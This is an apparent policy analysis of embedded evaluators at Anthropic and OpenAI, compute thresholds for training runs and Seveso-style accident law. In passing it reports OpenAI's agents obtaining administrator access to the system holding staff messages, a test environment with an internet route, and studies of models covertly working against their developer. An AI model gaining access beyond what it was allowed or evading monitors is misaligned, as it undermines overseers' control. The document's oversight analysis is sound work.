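David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 conducting the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and found previously unknown gaps in Anthropic's agent monitoring. According to METR (2026), the exercise produced a 26-page report for Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff received even a redacted version. Charnock and colleagues add that METR's public account describes no escalation process for use if Anthropic had refused to fix something.

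METR's *Updates* page describes a second trial, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Two trials are a small sample, but in both, one or two skilled outsiders found previously unknown faults within three weeks, which suggests that there were many to find.

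On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a researcher's resignation and public warning about human extinction by committing the company to host outside evaluators with ongoing access. Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators would have desks, badges and a right to publish their key findings without editorial control, including findings about what access the company had refused. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day.

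The companies were more cautious once they negotiated the terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open.

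Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

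METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of access, where an evaluator examines a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval.

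OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Apollo's agreement is the best documented. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will see unreleased models, training data and flagged behaviour, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

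A potentially very important term of Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. For example, an engineer's remark that everyone ignores a certain alert could stay out of the report until Apollo confirmed it in the logs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That criticism seems right, at least for now, because Apollo's assessment is a pilot with an end date and a set list of questions.

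By December 2026, one developer was hosting a team with access close to an employee's, and another had agreed to a set of time-limited assessments. Both arrangements are voluntary.

### How much the public can check

A separate METR project at Anthropic shows how redaction can affect a report. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team saw internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

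METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions in the acceleration assessment make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and noted that the project was separate from the new embedded team.

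McCandlish's reason is serious, because describing what makes AI research faster would itself speed it up. But the public must then rely on METR's judgment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thinks this is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can vouch that a company meets an accepted standard, but no such standard exists yet, and other researchers need the evidence to develop one.

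A government supervisor could ease part of this problem by reading the unredacted report. Outside researchers would still lack the evidence Cotra wants them to have, but someone other than the evaluator and the host could check the conclusions.

### What GovAI recommends

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, published their design for embedded assessments in September, before Anthropic or OpenAI had announced their terms. They recommend continuous assessments, with targeted investigations prompted by serious incidents or material changes. Where continuous assessments are not yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews that last as long as the questions require, as an interim step towards a permanent presence. METR's team at Anthropic roughly fits the main recommendation, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI are closer to a periodic review.

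They want a detailed public report at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the limits of the work and any recommendations that the developer has not yet carried out. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts, with a timetable, and its reasons for declining the others. Requiring this response is useful because the developer could otherwise easily ignore the report.

The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Anthropic's and Apollo's written terms both come close to this. METR's 11-week project shows that if the subject is itself commercially sensitive, a right to redact only confidential information can still let the developer redact most of the important evidence.

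The recommendations on escalation matter most in light of Silicon Valley Bank. Evaluators would first report to a named senior employee responsible for safety and formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, a largely unredacted report on the most serious cases the company has failed to address would go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues do not examine which criteria should trigger each step. This is a significant gap, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had ways to escalate and did not use them soon enough. A simple rule might be to move any weakness up a level automatically if it is still open after an agreed number of days, so that nobody has to decide to escalate it.

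### Does permanent presence make surprise unnecessary?

There is a fairly strong argument that permanent presence serves the same purpose as surprise. Surprise helps inspectors see ordinary conditions, and someone who is there every day sees them anyway. Zou found no sign of gaming at the air monitors that ran every day. A company would also find it hard to hide its usual practices for months from people who work alongside its engineers.

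Six evaluators can read only a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer's agents do, whereas an air monitor that runs every day measures whatever air reaches it. The company's staff may also learn what the evaluators aren't checking. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that employees might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't observe.

The security rules that make deep access acceptable can also reveal to the developer what evaluators are investigating. Evaluators are to work on company-managed laptops, and the company may log and monitor their activity. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it lets the company see which files an evaluator opens, perhaps before the evaluator has understood them. A manager who knew that an evaluator had begun reading the scheduler's records for one cluster would have some warning of the questions that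 might follow. The developer could reduce this risk by sending the access logs to a security team that has no part in the work under review and may not discuss the logs with the people doing that work.

Nuclear regulators still use surprise even with resident inspectors. Residents work some nights and weekends, and the rule against announcing an inspector's presence applies even to residents whom everyone at the plant knows. Permanent presence can therefore probably replace unannounced visits to an AI developer, but evaluators still need to choose samples, systems and interviewees without notice. A regulator would also need surprise visits for any developer without resident evaluators.

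### Capture

Officials who work inside a company for a long time are at risk of regulatory capture, which has two main forms. They may go easy on the company in the hope of a job there, or they may absorb the views of clever and friendly colleagues. Supervision is more vulnerable to both than ordinary rule enforcement because it depends more on officials' discretion.

Banking provides evidence of the second form. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it supervised banks. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and avoided conflict. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

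Evidence on why some examiners are more lenient than others comes from state-chartered banks, where state and federal examiners alternate inspections on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The difference was related to how much weight the regulators gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to the regulators' resources. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

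For a year after leaving, certain senior US bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, covering the host's competitors as well. These periods are worth having, partly because they also protect trade secrets, but they only reduce the influence of a hoped-for job. Rotation can limit how familiar evaluators become with their hosts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits a resident to seven years at one site, and an AI evaluator should probably move much sooner. However, each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and there are few qualified people to rotate.

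A cheaper remedy is to have colleagues who do not work inside the developer review the findings. A reviewer who has never met the engineers can ask why a weakness that looked alarming in week two was called "minor" by week ten. But reviewers need to read the evidence, and in the March pilot only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted report. An agreement that relies on this remedy should therefore give at least a few people outside the company full access to the evidence.

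### The guest who can be shown the door

Capture affects both officials and private evaluators, but dependence on the host is mostly a problem for private evaluators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield objects that an evaluator who is there by invitation and can be told to leave is not providing oversight. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement, choose a more lenient evaluator next time or interpret "confidential" more broadly. Evaluators know this and may soften their reports before the developer does any of it.

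There is some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, openly disagrees with its host. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. On the same day, METR also publicised the extent of Anthropic's redactions. Losing one host would not ruin METR, because it has other sources of money and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. An evaluator that depended on fees from the companies it assessed would find it harder to be this candid.

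These examples show that an embedded evaluator can criticise a developer on a matter that the developer is willing to discuss. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a developer should stop a profitable project. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners in large banks, but a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, and the regulator that employs them can order the bank to change.

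Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy in its suggestions for legislation. According to The Decoder, the proposal would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient reviewer. Assignment by a third party would remove much of the pressure to please the host. It would work better if the developer also needed the assigning body's consent to dismiss an evaluator, and paid into a common fund instead of paying the evaluator directly.

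The other difficulty with voluntary access is that developers can choose not to invite anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted the risk that evaluators will embarrass them or create evidence for lawsuits, while companies that don't host evaluators avoid both risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage hosting altogether. The most careless developers also have the most to lose from an evaluator, so voluntary schemes will tend to miss the companies where an outsider would find the most problems. The White House accord narrows this gap only slightly, because it doesn't require auditors to have employee-like access and binds only its signatories.

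Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside review can't help at a company with no evaluators. Only a law can put someone there, either an official or a private evaluator appointed by a public body. The voluntary pilots would still help whoever writes that law, because much of the practical detail, from laptops to redaction categories, has been worked out. Evaluators also gained experience inside two frontier developers that few regulators could match today.

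## Tracking large training runs

Inspectors and embedded evaluators can examine only the work they know about, and a frontier developer's largest piece of work is usually a training run. Officials who hear of a run before it starts can ask how the company will protect the resulting model, arrange to see the riskiest tests, and check afterwards whether the run matched its description. But they have to choose which runs to examine before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. European and American lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in a run as the criterion.

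### Why regulators count computation

The legal unit for measuring training runs is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even release. They know much earlier roughly how much computation they will use, because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that computation combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission still calls it an imperfect proxy for ability and may use another measure later.

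Frontier training is conspicuous because it needs huge data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. Many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear export controls cover. A high compute threshold for tracking also exempts almost everyone other than frontier developers.

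### The arithmetic of a run

For a large language model, a standard rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The formula has a factor of six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the usual practice is to count only those.

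For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 4% below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on equipment, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Its worked examples assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half of that. On those assumptions, the run needs about 2.2 million chip-days. The table adds a less optimistic case and assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling.

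| H100 chips | Days at 50% of peak | Days at 35% of peak | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 225 | 321 | 14 megawatts |
| 25,000 | 90 | 128 | 35 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 22 | 32 | 140 megawatts |

Newer chips would need fewer units and less power for the same run.

Now suppose the developer adds 10% more computation for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The total rises to 1.056 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) explicitly counts computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It also covers anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computation to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer is therefore covered from the first day of training if it planned the extra 10% from the start, and otherwise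 from the day it decides to add it.

In the EU, the extra 10% does not affect whether this model is covered, but the Commission's guidelines are more detailed about what to count. Companies should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. If a model generates 100 practice answers and learns from the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, so long as the data are not public. Companies may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers.

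California's definition doesn't say whether generating practice answers is part of reinforcement learning. In the example, more than about 4.2% extra compute puts the model over the threshold. If two-thirds of the reinforcement learning compute went into generating answers, a company that left this out would count only 3.3% extra and conclude it was below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a reported 9.6 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. For a developer near the threshold, coverage may therefore depend on how it counts compute. The largest developers can't avoid coverage this way, since one model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under California's law.

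### What developers have to report

EU law imposes the clearest duty to report a training run. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run, and to keep tracking it if the estimate is below the threshold. The notice should give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the company calculated it. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company.

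If a company finished its estimate the day before a 90-day training run began and took the full two weeks to notify officials, they would learn of the run when it was about 14% complete. With 100,000 chips, the run would be short enough that they would learn of it more than halfway through.

The duty also applies only to companies that place a model on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can include a model used only in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others. A company that trains a model purely for its own research probably does not have to give notice. Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in the coverage of internal models elsewhere in the Act.

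California's SB 53 sets a threshold but doesn't require developers to announce a training run. It requires them to publish a safety framework, report when they release a model, and submit risk summaries and incident reports. State officials may therefore learn of a model only months after training began. New York and Illinois use the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

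For a little over a year, the United States had a federal reporting scheme. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the models, and the results of safety tests. The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 25,000-chip cluster in the example would have been too small to report, even though it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 94 days. Officials would have learned of the run only through the separate duty to report models.

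The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed permanent rules that September. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on that quarter's work and their plans for the following six months, then answer any follow-up questions within 30 days. A developer that stopped doing such work would have had to keep filing until it reported no changes seven times.

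President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The six-month outlook was probably the most useful part of the old scheme, because it would have let officials plan a visit before a training run began. The EU's rule can give them much less warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the federal order of June 2026 as an expansion of voluntary oversight that does not require licensing or preclearance.

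### From notice to permission

Proposals for tracking runs often combine powers of very different strength. Suppose the developer in the example plans to start its 90-day run on 1 March.

Under a duty of notice, a developer must tell officials how large a training run will be before starting it, but it doesn't need their approval. This adds little work, since a company about to spend heavily on a run has already estimated its size.

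If the law also requires a risk assessment, the company must explain in February what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will keep the weights secure and which tests it will run. Belfield suggests this could be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Officials or independent assessors could comment on it, but the company would still decide. The security section would probably be more reliable than the rest, because officials can inspect security controls before training starts, whereas a forecast of the model's hacking ability is partly a guess. The EU comes close to requiring such an assessment. The Commission treats the main pretraining run as the start of a model's life and expects companies to assess risks continuously from then on, so the duty would begin on 1 March.

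Under a permission rule, a training run can't start until a regulator approves it. Belfield sees this as a possible later step and compares it to the approval that some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches need. Mistakes in using this power would also be the most expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour, 25,000 idle chips cost $1.2 million a day, although the company could use some of them for other work. None of the laws described above requires permission, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that the government be able to block risky training.

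Finally, officials can check on the run while it is happening. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and a regulator could require them to test a copy after every 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about every 19 days in the example. These tests can reveal abilities that nobody predicted. But a half-trained model may look less capable than it will after post-training, so testing would have to continue after the main run ends.

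Requiring notice of a training run and checks during it seems much easier to defend than requiring permission to start it. A regulator that must approve a run has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, so it will either approve nearly everything or refuse on thin evidence. If it instead receives notice and test results, it can wait until there is something to judge. Requiring permission would make more sense if officials could reliably forecast a model's abilities, or if the run itself were likely to cause harm before anyone could stop it.

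### How officials could check a declaration

Suppose a developer declares that a training run used 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 H100s over 90 days. Officials could compare this with several kinds of record, some of which the developer does not control.

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many it used and for how long. A supervisor can check the developer's account against the provider's invoices, though the provider may not know what the chips were computing. The 2023 US executive order on AI called for rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs, including those arranged through resellers. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so this check is unavailable for much of their work.

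Electricity records can rule out some false declarations. The example run would draw about 35 megawatts for 90 days, or 75 gigawatt-hours. Even at full rated speed, 25,000 H100s could complete only about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, or twice that with less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Inspectors could therefore use the records to rule out a completed run of 10²⁷ FLOP at that site, but not to tell whether the total was just above or just below 10²⁶. They also couldn't easily use them to distinguish training from answering customers' questions.

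Chip records can help officials find equipment that a company has not declared. If manufacturers' sales records show that a developer bought 60,000 chips and its declared sites hold 40,000, officials know to ask about the other 20,000. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier, recording it in a registry and auditing its owners at random. Belfield also describes having an auditor send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which protects the company's secrets but leaves most other questions unanswered.

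Inspectors could learn more by checking cluster logs on site. The scheduler should show about 54 million chip-hours for the declared run. Inspectors can estimate the training compute from this figure and, separately, from the size of the saved model and the number of tokens in its training data. The two estimates should roughly agree. If the model's size and data imply 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the chip-hours imply 50% more, the difference might come from slow hardware, repeated work after crashes, or a second model. An engineer could explain the cause, and inspectors could check the explanation against the logs.

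The most far-reaching proposal is whole-lab inspection. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a joint slowdown without new technology by placing inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but could not change anything. They might use AI agents to search these records for possible violations. They would pay special attention to the jobs using the most computation, and could check whether AI systems were designing their successors. To look for projects outside the known companies, governments would compare chip sales with declared equipment and examine satellite images and electricity use.

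Tracking large runs at a known company seems workable, because a job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks is hard to hide from inspectors who can read the scheduler and question the engineers. But the inspectors would depend heavily on the company's own records. METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track internal computing, and OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to the system that held their messages. Inspectors would also find it harder to enforce the finer limits that the article suggests, such as allowing post-training for safety while restricting post-training that adds general abilities, because the same training can do both.

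Inspectors could also expose trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that little would be lost, because staff move between companies and a determined state can already steal what it wants. That probably underestimates how much easier it is for a state to receive secrets every day from an inspector than to steal them. Using only inspectors from the developer's own government would avoid most of this problem, but it couldn't reassure a foreign rival.

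### What a count of FLOP misses

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, far below California's threshold. At the same time, companies keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold also catches more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 2023 threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it. Raising a threshold would spare ordinary models, but catching efficient ones would require lowering it.

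Officials can revise the rules, which partly answers the objection. The Commission can change the EU threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. A more durable solution would be to use computation mainly to identify companies and then supervise all their important work, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

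Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is a more specific gap. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes only 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, even if its teacher was the 400-billion-parameter model above. The Commission lets companies leave out the teacher's training but counts the computation used to generate non-public training data. Generating all 20 trillion tokens with the larger model would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the smaller model above the threshold. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the data, the total would be 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold.

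New York's legislature tried to close this gap. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the first version of the law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation. But the final version uses California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and that definition doesn't mention distillation. The gap matters more when a company distils somebody else's model, since a company that trained both models is already under the law because of the larger one.

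A count of training computation leaves out the computation used to run a model, however large. A developer can make a model more effective without further training by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies together. Officials could track how a company divides all its computing power, including the share that its own AI agents use. AI Frontiers proposes this for whole-lab inspections, but this tracking requires continuing access to the company's records, which a one-time notice can't provide.

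Splitting a run into stages does little to help a company avoid the rules, because California and the EU both add later training to the total. The EU also counts the computation used to train any separate models whose weights a company merges. Splitting the work between companies is an easier way to avoid the rules, because under the Commission's interpretation, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, which in the example is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

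A developer could also spread one run over several sites. This wouldn't change the FLOP total, but four sites drawing 35 megawatts each are less conspicuous than one drawing 140. The 2023 order's definition of a cluster covered only machines in a single data centre, so it would not have covered any of the four. Belfield concedes that the case for regulating by computation becomes much weaker if distributed training improves substantially, or if better algorithms greatly reduce the computation developers need.

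A company can't avoid the EU's rules by training a model abroad if it later sells the model in Europe. New York's law will apply to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. But a model trained and used entirely elsewhere may fall outside both. To find such training runs, governments would have to rely on chip records and agreements with other countries.

Another objection is that a large run is not dangerous in itself, which the Commission partly accepts. In its view, a model trained only to forecast the weather is not a general-purpose model, however much computation it used. A company above the threshold can also present benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, although it can't use its safeguards to avoid classification. The size of a run is therefore a reasonable ground for questioning the company, but a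 poor one for stopping the run.

The 2026 incidents partly support the objection, because many of them arose from badly isolated tests and careless internal use. Counting FLOP would not have revealed that OpenAI's test environment had a route to the internet. But an official who knew that a large model was in development could have asked, before it was finished, when the hacking tests would begin, which cluster would host them and who had the authority to stop them.

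## How major-accident law joins prevention, inspection and incident reporting

European Union (EU) law requires operators of dangerous chemical sites to answer questions like these in writing, and officials then visit to check the answers. The rules are in *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III. It is the EU's main law on major-accident prevention, and it requires operators to foresee, prevent and limit rare, severe accidents. Current AI laws contain versions of many of its parts but do little to connect them.

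### Where the rules came from

On 10 July 1976, an uncontrolled reaction at a chemical plant in Meda, near Milan, released a cloud of extremely toxic dioxin over the neighbouring town of Seveso. The plant made trichlorophenol, which is used in herbicides. According to *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026), the causes included faster production and badly managed procedures, and thousands of people were exposed.

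The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982. The directive required governments to report major accidents to a shared database, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The EU replaced the directive in 1996 and again in 2012, when it tightened the provisions on inspection and public information.

### What an operator must do before anything goes wrong

Seveso III covers sites that hold more than a listed quantity of a dangerous substance and divides them into two tiers. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. A site with several substances is also covered if their quantities, each divided by its threshold, add up to more than 1. For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia (whose lower threshold is 50) give 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which puts the site in the lower tier even though neither substance would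 do so alone. In 2022 the law covered 11,059 sites, about 43% of them in the upper tier.

According to the Major Accident Hazards Bureau's *The EU Seveso Directive*, the Directive sets a single performance standard: operators must take all necessary measures to prevent accidents and limit their consequences. It doesn't specify which equipment, such as valves, they must install. Its other duties exist mostly to make operators show that they meet the standard.

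Every operator writes a fairly short prevention policy that sets out the company's aims, who is responsible for them and how the company plans to keep improving. Upper-tier operators also need a safety management system, a set of procedures for carrying out the policy, including one for recording and investigating near misses.

Upper-tier operators must write a safety report. In it, they describe the site, work out how a major accident could happen, estimate how likely and how bad each scenario is, and argue that their measures are adequate. They send the report to the authority before building or starting up a new plant, and the authority must respond with its conclusions. Operators must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, before making any change that could significantly affect the hazards, and whenever new knowledge justifies it, including knowledge from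 near misses.

The safety report supplies the scenarios for two emergency plans. The operator writes one for the site, and public authorities write another for the area outside it, using information from the operator. The authorities must test the external plan at least every three years, though in 2022 they had not done so for 21% of the plans, mostly because of the pandemic.

### How inspections and accidents feed back

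Officials must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless they have set different intervals after systematically appraising each site's hazards and compliance record. They examine technical, organisational and managerial systems and check that the safety report adequately reflects conditions at the site, so the report gives them a list of claims to test. But under the Directive, inspections must not depend on receiving a report, so an operator can't delay a visit by submitting one late.

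Officials must also carry out non-routine inspections as soon as possible to investigate serious complaints, serious accidents, near misses and breaches of the rules. Within four months of any inspection, they must send the operator their conclusions and the actions it must take, and they must ensure that it takes those actions within a reasonable time. If they find an important breach, they must inspect again within six months.

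After a major accident, the operator must inform the authority as soon as practicable, explain what happened and say how it will prevent a recurrence. The authority investigates, and the operator must review its safety report, so the next inspectors work from one that takes the accident into account. Governments also report major accidents, and near misses of particular technical interest, to the EU database so that operators elsewhere can learn from them.

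The authority must prohibit the operation of a site, or the relevant part of it, if the operator's precautions are seriously deficient. Ignoring the actions listed in an inspection report can count as a serious deficiency. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), nine member states imposed such prohibitions on 67 sites between 2019 and 2022, or 0.6% of the total.

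### Does it work?

The evidence that Seveso rules prevent accidents is weaker than their reputation suggests. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) counted 421 major accidents from 2000 to 2014, or about 30 a year. The annual number stayed roughly stable while the law expanded to more sites, and deaths seemed to fall. But reliable accident figures begin only in 1991, nine years after the first Directive, so nobody can compare accident rates before and after it. There is also no control group of similar sites without the rules.

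The 2025 report gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for 2019–2022, but that figure matches all 87 entries in the database, including 24 near misses and one entry of another kind. The 62 major accidents alone average 15.5 a year. That is probably too low, because governments often take six months to two years to publish an entry, and the United Kingdom had left the EU by then.

According to the 2017 report, some countries were weak on inspections and on testing emergency plans, but there was no evidence of higher accident rates in those countries. This is probably because major accidents are too rare for one country's figures to show a moderate effect, rather than because inspections achieve little.

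Operators mostly think the rules help. *F-SEVESO Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (Salvi, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 102 companies and industry associations about the previous version of the law, and 89% said it made sites recognisably safer than sites it did not cover. This is some evidence that the law works, since companies have little reason to praise rules that cost them money, but it is only opinion. When interviewers asked about accident rates, three of the five who answered saw an improvement and two saw none. Several said commitment from top management, or fear for the company's image, mattered more than regulation.

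The Californian study of workplace injuries is better evidence than Seveso III that inspection reduces harm, but Seveso III is more useful as a design because it shows how to make a company's own analysis, official inspections and accident reports depend on one another.

### What frontier developers have instead

The table compares each part of Seveso III with its nearest equivalent in frontier AI.

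| Seveso III | Nearest equivalent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for listed substances | Thresholds for training computation and revenue | Computation is a rough guide to danger |
| Prevention policy | Published safety framework | The company mostly chooses its own limits and tests |
| Safety report | Model reports in the EU; risk reports and summaries in the US | Weak coverage of internal models; officials need not assess the argument before work starts |
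| Internal and external emergency plans | The company's incident response plan | No public body plans for effects on outsiders |
| Routine inspection | Voluntary evaluators; private audits | No regular visits by officials |
| Accident notification | Incident reports | High thresholds; few near misses |
| Inspection after an accident or near miss | Investigators whom the company invites | No official has a standing duty to investigate |
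| Prohibition of a site or part of it | Some powers over models on the market | Little that clearly reaches an internal test |

Safety frameworks are the most developed of these, but they are newer and less rigorous than they may look. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares developers' early commitments to a minimum viable product, a first version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Google DeepMind, for example, called its 2024 framework exploratory. Karnofsky thinks critics should focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies list open questions and eventually resolve them. An inspector could check these things fairly easily.

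The lack of links between prevention, inspection and incident reporting probably matters more than the absence of any one of them. In California, for example, an incident report does not trigger an inspection. The EU Code comes closer. Signatories must update their report on a model if something seriously undermines the argument that its risks are acceptable, and an incident could do that. But this duty is clearest for models on the market, so it might not cover internal tests.

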